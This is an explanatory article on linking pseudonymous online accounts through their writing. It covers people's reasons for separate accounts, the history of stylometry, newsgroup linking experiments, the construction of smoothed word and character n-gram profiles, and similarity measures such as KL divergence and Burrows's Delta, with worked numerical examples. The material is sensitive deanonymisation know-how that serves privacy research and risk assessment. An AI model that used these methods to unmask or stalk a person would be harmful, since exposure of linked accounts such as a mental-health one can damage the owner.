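# Linking a person's online accounts from their writing: word-frequency profiles, accuracy, privacy risk and defences

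## Pseudonymous accounts and what writing reveals about their owner

Account linking means deciding that two online accounts belong to the same person, often by comparing their posts. It matters most for pseudonymous accounts, where posts accumulate under a name that does not reveal the owner. For example, a hospital laboratory worker might use one pseudonym to grumble about shifts and ask about equipment in a forum for laboratory staff, and another to post in a forum for people with bipolar disorder about medication and the weeks when work was impossible. Colleagues who read the staff forum could probably guess who owns the work account, which does little harm as long as nobody links it to the other one. If somebody does, the colleagues can also read about the illness.

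People keep accounts apart for reasons much like this. Wohn, Yuan and Siri (2021), in *The Many Facets of Me*, interviewed 21 US users of Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. One had a sexual-health question that he did not want on the account he used for moderating. Another worked for his university and criticised it from a separate account in case his superiors were reading. A third had given his views on abortion under his only username, and someone later found them in his post history and brought them up in a thread unrelated to politics to persuade others not to listen to him. Some had less sensitive reasons, such as wanting to see crochet posts without memes. Because of this mix, and because most interviewees were students, the study is more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common each one is. Gorissen (2024), in *It's Just a Distance Thing*,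 found that some of 23 people who had written publicly about sexual violence also used several accounts on one platform to control who saw what.

Some of these accounts are throwaways, which the owner drops after a post or two. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, treat them separately from standard pseudonymous accounts. This distinction matters a lot for linking, because a throwaway leaves hardly any text to compare. Lasting accounts leave much more, often on many subjects. *Posting patterns in peer online support forums*, a study of Reddit users with a bipolar diagnosis, found that more than half posted frequently both in mental-health subreddits and in others. Khor and Choi (2026), in *Self-Identified Age Cohorts and Personal Experience Sharing in Pseudonymous Online Spaces*, collected the posts of 848 Reddit users aged fifty and over and picked out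 569,107 sentences about personal experience. About a fifth concerned health and a third concerned work or money.

Deanonymisation, which connects a pseudonymous account to a real-world identity, is a further step beyond linking two accounts. If one of the linked accounts carries its owner's name, the link also identifies the owner of the other. Even without a name, a link can make a harmless statement harmful by exposing it in a different setting. Backes, Berrang and Manoharan (2015), in *How well do you blend into the crowd?*, give the example of a Christian who has no reason to hide his religion in a Christian community but may want to in a political discussion. They conclude that no fixed list of "personal information" covers what a person needs to protect, because the critical details differ between people and communities.

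### Attribution, verification and linking

Most research on identifying authors deals with two tasks that are simpler than account linking. Authorship attribution picks the most likely author of an unknown text from a set of candidates, using samples of each candidate's writing. Authorship verification determines whether the same person wrote two texts. Account linking takes everything posted under one name and searches a candidate pool, the set of accounts that might include a match, for others with the same owner. It has to rank many candidates, as attribution does, and then decide whether the top-ranked account belongs to the same person, as verification does.

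One reason it is hard to link accounts from their writing is the size of the pool to be searched. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods on 428,150 documents. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the best at verification. Given one pair of texts by the same author and one pair by different authors, it rated the same-author pair as more alike about 97% of the time. When it had to search 21,808 documents for others by the same author as a given text, it placed one in its top five for only 25% of the texts.

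These two results are compatible. If the model's cut-off is set so that it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at the same rate, that error rate is 7.6%. This may be tolerable when there is one candidate to judge, but with 21,808 candidates it lets through roughly 1,650 documents by other people. Most of the documents were far shorter than the history of an active account, which made the test harder. However, the pool mixed ten languages, which made it easier, because a Korean text is easy to rule out as the partner of a Spanish one.

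The other difficulty is that the pool may hold no true match. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) gives the usual distinction between closed-set problems, where the author is always among the candidates, and open-set problems, where the author may be absent and the method must detect that. Linking accounts across forums is normally open-set. Suppose the illness forum has 1,000 accounts, and only 20 of them have owners who also post in the laboratory forum. All 1,000 still have a closest match among the laboratory accounts, so a method that always links the closest match will make 980 false links even if it gets all 20 true ones right. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) therefore define the attacker's task to include abstaining when there is no match, and point out that almost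 any guess is likely to be wrong where matches are rare.

### From word lengths to function words

The idea that counting can identify a writer is much older than the internet. Hai-Jew's *A Light Stroll through Computational Stylometry and its Early Potential* traces stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to 1851, when the English logician Augustus De Morgan applied it to the letters of Paul, using average word length as his measure. The physicist T. C. Mendenhall thought the average discarded too much information, and in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887) he plotted how many words of each length a writer used in every thousand. Two successive thousand-word passages of *Vanity Fair* averaged 4.507 and 4.508 letters per word but had visibly different curves.

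That example is evidence both for and against the method, since Thackeray wrote both stretches. Mendenhall responded by counting more words. He came to believe that 100,000 words would establish a writer's curve, though he had not counted that many for anyone. At 10,000 words each, the curves for Dickens and Thackeray were still surprisingly close. He also saw that strikingly different curves are strong evidence against a common author, but matching curves are weaker evidence for one, because two writers might happen to share a curve.

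In one of his smaller tests, Mendenhall compared two addresses on the labour question by Edward Atkinson, one given to workingmen in Providence and the other to alumni of a theological seminary. The addresses were the same in substance and sounded markedly different in style, but their word-length curves were strikingly alike. Mendenhall thought the method might pick up traits that a writer would not try to hide, "being himself unaware of their existence".

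Word length and sentence length both turned out to be crude measures for identifying an author. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays of 1787–88 in support of the US Constitution, 12 of which had been attributed to both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. An earlier count had put the average sentence at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Subject words were no better, because their rates depend more on the topic than on the author. The word "war", for example, is common in an essay on the armed forces and rare in one on voting.

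Mosteller and Wallace succeeded with function words, the common grammatical words such as "of", "by" and "to" that people need whatever the subject. Their best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay would therefore contain an average of about six if Hamilton wrote it and a third of one if Madison did. Counts of "upon" roughly follow the Poisson law, the standard formula for rare events, so the chance of finding none is about *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and *e*⁻¹ᐟ³, or 72%, for Madison. An essay of this length by Madison is almost 300 times as likely to lack "upon" as one by Hamilton. Few words separate two people that well, so Mosteller and Wallace combined the weaker evidence of many others and attributed all 12 papers to Madison.

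Later researchers explain the success of function words much as Mendenhall explained his curves. Gill and Swartz (2011) describe them as indicators of an author's unconscious stylistic preferences on any topic. It is probably safer to call these preferences partly unconscious, since a writer can decide to stop using "upon", though hardly anyone monitors their use of "of" and "to" through a thousand posts. The *Federalist* case was easy in most respects, because there were two candidates with long samples from both, all the texts were in one genre, and the true author was almost certainly one of the two.

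### Word tables

Methods for online text usually count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or characters, rather than function words alone. The phrase "I have no idea" contains four unigrams (single words) and three bigrams ("I have", "have no", "no idea").

In most of this work, a language model is a table that gives each n-gram a probability. If an account has posted 20,000 words and 90 of them are "because", the entry for "because" is 90/20,000, or 0.0045. Backes and colleagues built a table like this for each Reddit user from the single words in their comments, and that table is the account's profile.

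A table of how often a person uses each word is one kind of language model. It ignores word order and cannot answer a question, but it is enough to compare two people's writing. A chatbot runs on a very different kind, a neural network that calculates new probabilities for each next word from all the words before it.

### Rao and Rohatgi's test on newsgroups

In *Can Pseudonymity Really Guarantee Privacy?*, IBM researchers Rao and Rohatgi (2000) applied these ideas to pseudonyms. Privacy tools of the time concentrated on hiding where a message came from, but Rao and Rohatgi argued that the text itself still identified the writer. They collected 53,914 articles from sci.crypt, a public newsgroup about cryptography, removed headers, signatures and quoted text, and kept the 117 people who had posted more than 50 articles and more than 5,000 words. For the 68 people who had written enough, they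 split the articles into an earlier and a later half and treated each half as a separate pseudonym. This gave 185 pseudonyms, 136 of which had a match in the set.

For each pseudonym, the researchers calculated the share of its words that each function word made up. Because the use of one function word depends on the use of others, they converted these shares into principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted mixes of the original frequencies, ordered by how far they spread the writers apart. They typically kept about 50 components, so each pseudonym became a point in a space of about 50 dimensions. They judged two pseudonyms to belong to the same person if each was the other's nearest neighbour.

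The method joined 40 of the 68 split writers correctly and made 2 false pairs. Its precision, the share of claimed links that are correct, was 95% (40 of 42). Its recall, the share of true links that it found, was 59% (40 of 68). When Rao and Rohatgi required more than 10,000 words per pseudonym, the method found 34 of 42 true pairs and made one false pair, so recall rose to 81% and precision to 97%. Results at about 6,500 words were almost as good.

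They also reported a "false positive rate" of 2.2% for the first test, meaning that 4 of the 185 pseudonyms ended up in a wrong pair. The term more often means the share of all non-matching pairs that a method wrongly calls a match. The 185 pseudonyms form 16,952 non-matching pairs, so by that definition the two wrong pairs give a rate of about 0.01%.

The test conditions favoured the method. Nearly three-quarters of the pseudonyms had a true match in the pool. Rao and Rohatgi warned that mutual nearest neighbours turn up even among random points, so false links would become a real problem where few people have a second account. Both halves of each writer's output also came from the same newsgroup, and only about 1% of the more than 10,000 people who had posted there wrote enough to qualify. Rao and Rohatgi thought that people who wrote only short messages were not yet at risk.

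Two smaller trials compared writing from different settings. The first covered seven people who had written enough in both the newsgroup sci.crypt and a mailing list about internet security. For five of them, their own newsgroup profile was the closest match to their mailing-list profile. For one it was the second closest, and for one it was far off. The second trial tried to link newsgroup posts to RFCs, the formal documents that set out internet standards. It went poorly, and Rao and Rohatgi suspected that the difference between casual and formal prose was the cause. The laboratory worker's two forums are both casual, which makes the accounts easier to link. But shift rotas and bipolar disorder are further apart as subjects than cryptography and internet security, and seven people are too few to show how much that matters.

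### Who might do the linking

Lermen and colleagues consider three kinds of adversary: someone who wants to expose the owner of an account, a stalker looking for a victim's other accounts, and someone assembling a person's scattered activity into one record. Backes and colleagues give the example of an employer, Alice, who receives an application from Bob and looks for his profiles on social networks. State investigators also have an interest in linking accounts, as do platforms, for instance when a banned user returns under a new name. Researchers link accounts to measure the risk.

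At a minimum, each of them needs public posts. The adversary in Backes and colleagues' model only observes what people publish, without breaking into anything or contacting the target. Public posts are also fairly easy to collect. Khor and Choi obtained up to 1,000 posts and 1,000 comments per user through Reddit's developer interface.

People trying to link accounts start with different information. A stalker who already knows one of the victim's accounts has a writing sample and needs only a pool of other accounts to search. If Alice relies on word frequencies, an application letter is less useful to her than it seems, because it is short and formal, and the RFC trial suggests that formal prose is a poor guide to how someone writes in a forum. She would do better with an account that Bob keeps under his real name. A platform holds sign-in records, and a state may be able to demand them,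 so both have other evidence besides word counts. Researchers can test a method without unmasking anyone by splitting a single account's writing in two, as Rao and Rohatgi did, and checking whether the method matches the halves.

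## Turning a person's posts into a word-frequency profile

Comparing two accounts requires turning each one's posts into numbers. A single forum comment may be only ten words long, too short to reveal anyone's habits, so most methods begin by pooling everything posted under one name. Wang (2023), in *Authorship identification under domain shift*, calls this the profile-based approach, while instance-based methods treat each document as a separate example. Pooling averages out chance differences between short posts. It also averages over subjects and moods, but the profile of someone who writes mostly about one topic will partly describe that topic.

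### From posts to probabilities

Software then splits the pooled text into tokens, the units it will count. Most tokens are words, but an emoticon or a web address can be one too. Some cases are arbitrary ("don't" can be one token or two), and applying the same rule to every account usually matters more than which rule is used. Analysts also clean the text at this stage, for example by lower-casing it, which can change which accounts match.

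The next step is counting. Backes, Berrang and colleagues, in *On Profile Linkability despite Anonymity in Social Media Systems* (2016), use this formula for the profile of a Reddit account:

Pr(*w* | account) = count(*w*) / total count

Here *w* is a word, and the total covers all the words being counted. Dividing by the total puts long and short accounts on the same scale, and the probabilities in each profile add up to 1.

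Suppose an analyst counts only four words, and each of three accounts has used them ten times in total. The table gives the counts, with probabilities in brackets.

| Account | reckon | basically | whilst | anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (0.6) | 1 (0.1) | 2 (0.2) | 1 (0.1) |
| B | 5 (0.5) | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.3) | 1 (0.1) |
| C | 1 (0.1) | 6 (0.6) | 0 (0.0) | 3 (0.3) |

A and B look similar, and C looks different. One way to check whether C's owner might have written A's posts is to calculate how probable A's ten words are under C's profile, by multiplying C's probabilities for each of those words: 0.1⁶ × 0.6 × 0² × 0.3. The result is zero because C has never used "whilst", so A's text is impossible under C's profile.

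That conclusion is far too strong. If "whilst" really made up a tenth of C's uses of these four words, a sample of ten would still lack it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A full vocabulary makes the problem much worse, because almost any account contains some word that another account lacks, even when the same person owns both. If a similarity measure multiplies probabilities, a single such word makes the whole product zero. Some other measures tolerate zeros.

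### Smoothing

Smoothing solves this by giving a small probability to words that an account has not yet used and lowering the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. The simplest method adds one to every count. C's count for "whilst" becomes 1 out of a new total of 14, which gives a probability of about 0.07.

Adding one to every count works badly when the vocabulary is large. An account with 20,000 words of posts might use 3,000 different words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Adding one to each of the 50,000 counts raises the total to 70,000, and 47,000 of that, about two-thirds of the profile, belongs to words the account has never used. Peng, Schuurmans and Wang (2004) note in *Augmenting Naive Bayes Classifiers with Statistical Language Models* that this kind of smoothing is usually less effective than more advanced methods.

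Witten-Bell smoothing is one of those methods. Vosoughi, Zhou and Roy (2016), in *Digital Stylometry*, used it to build single-word profiles of Twitter and Facebook accounts. It needs three numbers: *N*, the number of words in the account's posts, counting repeats; *T*, the number of different words among them; and *Z*, the number of words in the vocabulary that the account has not used. The probabilities are:

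for a word the account has used: Pr(*w*) = count(*w*) / (*N* + *T*)

for a word it has not used: Pr(*w*) = *T* / (*Z* × (*N* + *T*))

Every different word in the posts was new when it first appeared, so *T* also counts how many times a new word has appeared. An account that keeps producing new words will probably produce more, so the formula reserves a larger share of the probability for them. For the account with 20,000 words, that share is 3,000/23,000, or 13%, split equally among 47,000 unused words. Each gets about 0.000003, roughly a sixteenth of the probability of a word used once.

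In the four-word example, Witten-Bell gives "whilst", which C never used, the same probability as "anyway", which C used three times. C has *N* = 10, *T* = 3 and *Z* = 1, so "whilst" gets 3/13, or 0.23, because it is the only unused word and receives the whole reserved share. This problem disappears with a realistic vocabulary, but the method still gives every unused word the same probability, however common it is among other people.

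Mixing an account's profile with the average profile of its community avoids this. Suppose the community's probabilities for the four words are 0.30, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25, and the analyst gives the account's own profile a weight of 0.9 and the community's a weight of 0.1:

smoothed Pr(*w*) = 0.9 × Pr(*w* | account) + 0.1 × Pr(*w* | community)

For C and "whilst", this is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. The finished profiles are:

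| Account | reckon | basically | whilst | anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.570 | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.280 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.120 | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.295 |

A's text is now very improbable under C's profile, at about 5 in 100 billion, but no longer impossible.

Backes and colleagues (2015) define a community's average as the mean of its members' profiles, so every member counts equally. Pooling everyone's words instead would give more influence to members who write more. For example, if one member wrote 10,000 words and used "whilst" 10 times, and another wrote 1,000 words and used it 3 times, the mean of their rates is 0.002, but the pooled rate is about 0.0012.

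The choice of community also matters. If an analyst smooths the laboratory worker's staff-forum account with that forum's average, and the bipolar account with the other forum's average, the two profiles move towards different vocabularies and look less like the work of one person. Backes and colleagues kept separate counts for each profile, each subreddit and the whole of Reddit, so that they could smooth with the smallest grouping that two profiles had in common. Even with a shared average, too much smoothing makes all accounts look alike. The community weight of 0.1 is only an illustration, and a short account probably needs a higher one than a long account does.

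### How much text a profile needs

Smoothing prevents zeros, but it cannot recover habits that the posts are too short to show. If word counts roughly follow the Poisson law, as "upon" did in the *Federalist* papers, they typically vary by about the square root of the expected number. For the account described earlier, which used "because" 90 times in 20,000 words, that is about 9.5 uses, an error of around a tenth. In 1,000 words, the same person would be expected to use it 4.5 times, give or take 2.1, an error of nearly half. The error is proportionally larger for rarer words. Someone who writes "whilst" once every 5,000 words has an 82% chance of not using it at all in 1,000.

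Eder (2015), whose work Wang reviews, tested how much text reliable attribution needs by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from known authors. He put the minimum at about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and 2,500 for Latin prose. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of attributions were wrong. The figure for novels is not far from the 6,500 words per pseudonym that was enough for Rao and Rohatgi's newsgroup test.

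Other tests got good results from much less text. On a German verification benchmark by Kiefer and colleagues, also in Wang's survey, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1.0 at 900. The task was verification rather than attribution, and the methods and languages also differed, so it makes little sense to look for one minimum length for every task.

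Having more messages can make up for their short length, up to a point. Shrestha and colleagues (2017) tested, on tweets by 50 authors, a method that counted words and characters. Wang reports that its accuracy was 50.7% with 50 known tweets per author and 71.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 authors and 200 tweets each, it was 30.3%. Going from 50 to 1,000 tweets increased only the amount of known writing. Linking two accounts means comparing two pooled collections of posts, and the smaller one probably limits the result.

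The benefit of extra text eventually levels off. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) attributed long literary texts by how their function words follow one another. With 100,000 words from each of two candidate authors, it attributed texts of 20,000 to 30,000 words correctly 98.8% of the time. With 20,000 words from each candidate, accuracy for a play was still 96.9%. Few forum accounts contain anywhere near this much writing.

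Researchers usually leave out accounts with little text. Vosoughi and colleagues discarded anyone with fewer than 20 posts in a year on either site. Backes and colleagues' 2016 study treated each user's comments in each subreddit as a separate profile and kept only profiles with at least 100 comments, in subreddits with at least 100 profiles. They also dropped the three largest subreddits to save computing time. This left 58,091 of about 2.75 million profiles, or roughly 2%. Results from data like these apply to people who post a lot in one place, so they are a poor guide to the risk for someone who has left a dozen comments.

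Short profiles can also be misleading. In 2015 Backes and colleagues found that profiles with more comments were more similar to their closest neighbours in the same subreddit. They had expected users who posted more to be easier to tell apart from their peers. They attribute the result to longer histories spreading probability over more words, which evens out the peaks. A short profile may look distinctive simply because a few words happened to come up often. This doesn't help with linking, because the pattern will not reappear in the owner's other account.

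An analyst should therefore be careful when comparing a long profile with a short one. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, avoid part of the problem by matching sample sizes. Their method, LambdaG, checks whether a disputed text fits a model of the known author better than models of other people's writing. They build each of 100 comparison models from as many sentences as they have from the known author. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the same algorithm with samples matched by number of tokens.

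### Longer runs of words

In a single-word profile, "it's not good, it's bad" and "it's not bad, it's good" produce exactly the same counts. To take account of order, a model has to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it. The exact probability of a sequence of *k* words is:

Pr(w₁ w₂ … wₖ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

Nobody can estimate the later terms, because hardly any long sequence of words occurs twice. An n-gram model therefore looks back only *n* − 1 words:

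Pr(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ≈ Pr(wᵢ | wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A bigram model uses one previous word, and a unigram model uses none. Both estimate probabilities by counting. If an account has used "have" 80 times and followed it with "no" 4 times, the estimated probability of "no" after "have" is 4/80, or 0.05.

These tables soon become sparse, meaning that almost all their entries are zero. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible bigrams and a trillion possible trigrams. An account with 20,000 words of posts contains at most 19,999 bigrams, so it fills at most 0.02% of the bigram table. Many of the possible pairs are nonsense, but plenty of ordinary ones will be missing too. Peng and colleagues expect new n-grams in any new text because of Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very common and a great many are rare.

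If the account has never written "have no clue", the model looks up "no clue" instead, and if that is missing too, it uses "clue". This is called back-off, and the probabilities are scaled so that they still add up to 1. Nini and colleagues use a related method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a fixed amount (0.75 in their study) from the count of each sequence that has occurred and uses shorter sequences to distribute the probability this frees.

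Longer word sequences often add little, even with good smoothing. Wang reports that Peng and colleagues tried sequences of one to four words on a Greek authorship task and found no gain beyond single words under the best smoothing methods. Short posts provide even less data. *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics* (2020) points out that most words in a short text appear only once, which makes frequent function words more reliable. A particular pair of words will usually be rarer still.

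Single words can also reveal a good deal about a person's habits in casual writing. According to *Authorship detection of SMS messages using unigrams* (2014), text messages are hard to analyse grammatically because they are short and unstructured, but people differ in which shortened words they use and how often. In 2016, Backes and colleagues compared plain word frequencies with three other kinds of Reddit profile: a record of which words each account had used at all, frequencies with extra weight for words that few accounts use, and topic models, which group words by subject. The plain and weighted frequencies did best, with very similar results. None of the four profiles used longer n-grams, so the study does not show whether adding word pairs would have helped.

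Longer word sequences are more useful in formal prose. One academic may habitually write "it is known that" where another writes "it is well established that", and a table of single words captures such phrases poorly. Nini and colleagues tested different sequence lengths on twelve collections of texts. Sequences of two words were enough for chat messages and emails, but longer ones clearly helped with academic papers and news articles. Raising the limit from ten words to twenty did not improve results for any collection.

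A chat message has little room for a long sequence, which probably explains most of the difference. But Nini and colleagues also replaced most content words with labels such as NOUN and VERB before counting. This greatly shrinks the vocabulary, so long sequences repeat far more often. Without the labels, almost every ten-word sequence from a forum account would occur only once.

### Characters instead of words

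Counting runs of characters, including spaces and punctuation, also reduces sparsity. With an underscore for a space, the word "whilst" contains the trigrams "_wh", "whi", "hil", "ils", "lst" and "st_". A text with 60 different characters has 216,000 possible trigrams, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible three-word sequences, so an account's posts fill the table of character trigrams much faster.

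Character n-grams pick up some habits that word counts miss or scatter over many entries. "Organisation" and "organization" are unrelated entries in a word table, as are "realise" and "realize", but the trigrams "isa", "iza", "ise" and "ize" show the spelling preference across many words. Endings such as "ing" and "ed_" reflect tense. *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) adds punctuation, because some people use exclamation marks constantly and others hardly ever, and the balance of full stops and commas roughly indicates sentence length.

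Occasional typing errors also change a trigram profile less than a word profile. "Definitely" and the misspelling "definately" share five of their eight trigrams, but a word table counts them as different words. *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features* (2020) used n-grams for tweets partly because they can handle misspellings, emojis and punctuation.

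However, a character n-gram is harder to interpret. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "of the" and "if the" but also in "grief therapy". A high count might reflect the writer's grammar or the forum's subject, and an analyst can't tell which from the count alone. An explanation of why two accounts seem to match is much easier to check if it is something like "both often write 'reckon' and 'whilst'".

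Character n-grams have performed well in direct comparisons. Grieve (2007) tested 39 kinds of measurement on forty British newspaper columnists, and character bigrams and trigrams were the most successful single family. Using a profile of common words, Grieve identified the right columnist 45% of the time, and adding punctuation marks to the profile raised this to 61%.

Which character n-grams work best depends on the material. Sapkota and colleagues (2015) sorted trigrams by their position in a word and tested each type separately. On a news collection where the training and test texts came from the same domain, trigrams from the middle of words were among the best, with 61.0% accuracy, and those with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst, with 12.4%. On *Guardian* articles where the training and test texts came from different domains, trigrams with a punctuation mark in the middle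 were the most accurate, with 46.1%. An analyst who picks features by testing them within one forum may therefore pick the wrong ones for linking accounts across two forums.

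## Measuring how alike two profiles are

A similarity measure turns two profiles into a single number, which an analyst can use to rank candidates from closest to furthest. The simplest measures are based only on the two profiles. Others also account for how people in general use each word, and in a test on Twitter and Facebook accounts, these found the right match about three times as often as the simplest ones.

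### Comparing two profiles directly

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one profile predicts the words of another account. For profiles *P* and *Q* it is:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × log₂(*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*))

The Σ means adding up over all words. The result, in bits, is zero if the profiles are identical and has no upper limit.

In the four-word example, the KL divergence from A's unsmoothed word shares (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) is about 0.04 bits to B's smoothed profile and 1.85 bits to C's. At 1.85 bits, A's words are on average about 3.6 times (2^1.85) less probable under C's profile than under A's own. Nearly half of the 1.85 bits comes from "whilst", which C never used, so the result depends heavily on smoothing. With a community weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, "whilst" would add 1.53 bits rather than 0.86, and with no smoothing the divergence would be infinite. *Divergent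 discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016), a study of political hashtags, avoided KL divergence because tweets often contain words that are missing from the texts they are compared with.

KL divergence also depends on direction. It is 1.85 bits from A to C but 1.52 bits from C to A, and analysts often add the two values.

Cross-entropy is closely related:

H(*P*, *Q*) = −Σ *P*(*w*) × log₂ *Q*(*w*)

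Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of *P*, which measures how evenly an account spreads its words. A's entropy is 1.57 bits, so its cross-entropy is 1.61 bits with B and 3.42 with C. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, which is 3.1 for B and 10.7 for C. With no knowledge of the writer, a profile that gave all four words the same probability would have a perplexity of 4, so it would predict A's words better than C's profile does.

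*Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) also gives a formula for calculating perplexity from the probability of a whole text, Pr(text)^(−1/*n*), where *n* is the number of words. A's text had a probability of 5 in 100 billion under C's profile, which again gives a perplexity of 10.7. The formula averages over words, so it puts long and short texts on the same scale.

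For a fixed account A, all three measures rank the candidates in the same order, because A's entropy is the same for every candidate. The order can change if the analyst adds the reverse direction, because the candidate's own entropy then counts towards its perplexity. This favours accounts with a small, repetitive vocabulary.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each profile with the average of the two, *M*:

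JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

*M* includes every word that either account has used, so the calculation never divides by zero. The measure is the same whichever account comes first, and *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) gives its range in base 2 as 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no words in common. Calculated from the unsmoothed profiles, it is about 0.011 for A and B and 0.424 for A and C. The 0.424 is the sum of 0.143 each from "reckon" and "basically", 0.100 from "whilst" and 0.038 from "anyway", so an analyst can see which words separate the accounts.

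Common words have the most influence. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) shows that a word's contribution is proportional to its average frequency in the two texts, and that a word found in only one of them contributes exactly that average. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of one account's words and 4% of another's. The first account also uses "whilst" four times in 10,000 words, and the second never uses it. "The" adds about seven times as much to the divergence as "whilst", although the difference in "the" may only mean that one forum is more formal. In *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016) found that words in a particular frequency range dominate divergences of this family.

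Short accounts also make the estimated divergence too high, because chance differences between two samples count as real ones. According to *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023), the size of this bias depends on how long the texts are and how many different words they contain. Two short accounts with the same owner can therefore look less alike than two long accounts with different owners.

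### Weighing words against other people's use

Cosine similarity treats each profile as an arrow with one dimension per word and measures the angle between two arrows:

cos(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *Q*(*w*) / (‖*P*‖ × ‖*Q*‖)

‖*P*‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Profiles whose arrows point the same way score 1, and profiles with no words in common score 0. A and B score 0.98, and A and C score 0.34. With a full vocabulary, nearly all profiles would look alike, because words such as "the" and "to" make up so much of each one.

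TF-IDF, short for term frequency-inverse document frequency, reduces the weight of words that many accounts use before the comparison. It multiplies each word's share of an account's text by log(*N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that have used the word. With 1,000 accounts and base-10 logarithms, the multiplier is 0 for a word that all of them have used, 1 for a word that 100 have used, and 2 for a word that 10 have used.

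Two accounts therefore get a high score if they share words that few other people use. These words may reflect a writing habit, such as using "whilst", or a shared subject, such as a laboratory instrument, and TF-IDF picks up both. It also ignores some good evidence about style. Hamilton and Madison both used "upon", so the formula would give the word no weight in a pool of those two authors, even though how often they used it distinguishes them better than any other single word.

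Burrows's Delta keeps the common words but adjusts their scale. John Burrows introduced it in 2002 for literary texts, and *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) still uses it as one of two standard attribution methods. The analyst takes the most frequent words in a collection, usually between 50 and 500 according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), and converts each account's rate for each word into a z-score:

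*z*(*w*) = (*P*(*w*) − mean rate of *w*) / standard deviation of *w*

The standard deviation measures how much a word's rate varies between accounts. A z-score of 2 means that an account's rate is two standard deviations above the average. The programmer antirez, who built a Delta search for Hacker News comments, describes the z-score as measuring how far a person over-uses or under-uses each word. Delta is the average absolute difference between two accounts' z-scores.

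The next table uses the community averages from the smoothing example and invented standard deviations.

| | reckon | basically | whilst | anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A's z-score | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| B's z-score | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| C's z-score | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Delta is about 0.38 between A and B and 2.13 between A and C. A's and B's rates differ by 0.1 for both "reckon" and "whilst", but "whilst" adds twice as much to Delta because its rate varies half as much between accounts.

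Without this rescaling, grouping texts by author can work poorly. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, tried to group novels by author in English, French and German, with 75 novels by 25 authors in each language. When they left out the z-scores for the German novels, words outside the 100 most frequent had almost no effect, and those 100 were not enough to group the books well.

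Delta compares z-scores, which measure how far an account's rate for each word is from the mean in other people's writing. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that this mean cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another. If two accounts use "anyway" at the same rate, the word adds nothing to Delta, whether that rate is typical or very unusual. Delta therefore misses useful information, because a shared unusual rate is much better evidence of a common owner than a shared typical one.

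Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between the two sets of z-scores, does take this into account. Each word contributes the product of its two z-scores. A word that both accounts over-use, or both under-use, therefore raises their similarity score, while a word that both use at the average rate adds nothing. A and B score 0.92, and A and C score −0.92.

Cosine Delta also did better on literary texts. Evert and colleagues found that it grouped novels more accurately than Burrows's Delta and was less sensitive to how many words they counted. In *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution* (2022), Cosine Delta's best F1 score with ordinary word frequencies was 0.908, against 0.823 for Burrows's Delta. Evert and colleagues suggest that an author's style is a pattern of words used more or less than average, and that some of the author's texts show the pattern more strongly than others.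 Cosine Delta ignores the strength and compares only the pattern. Their follow-up, *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), supports this explanation. It may also apply to forum accounts, though most contain far less text than a novel.

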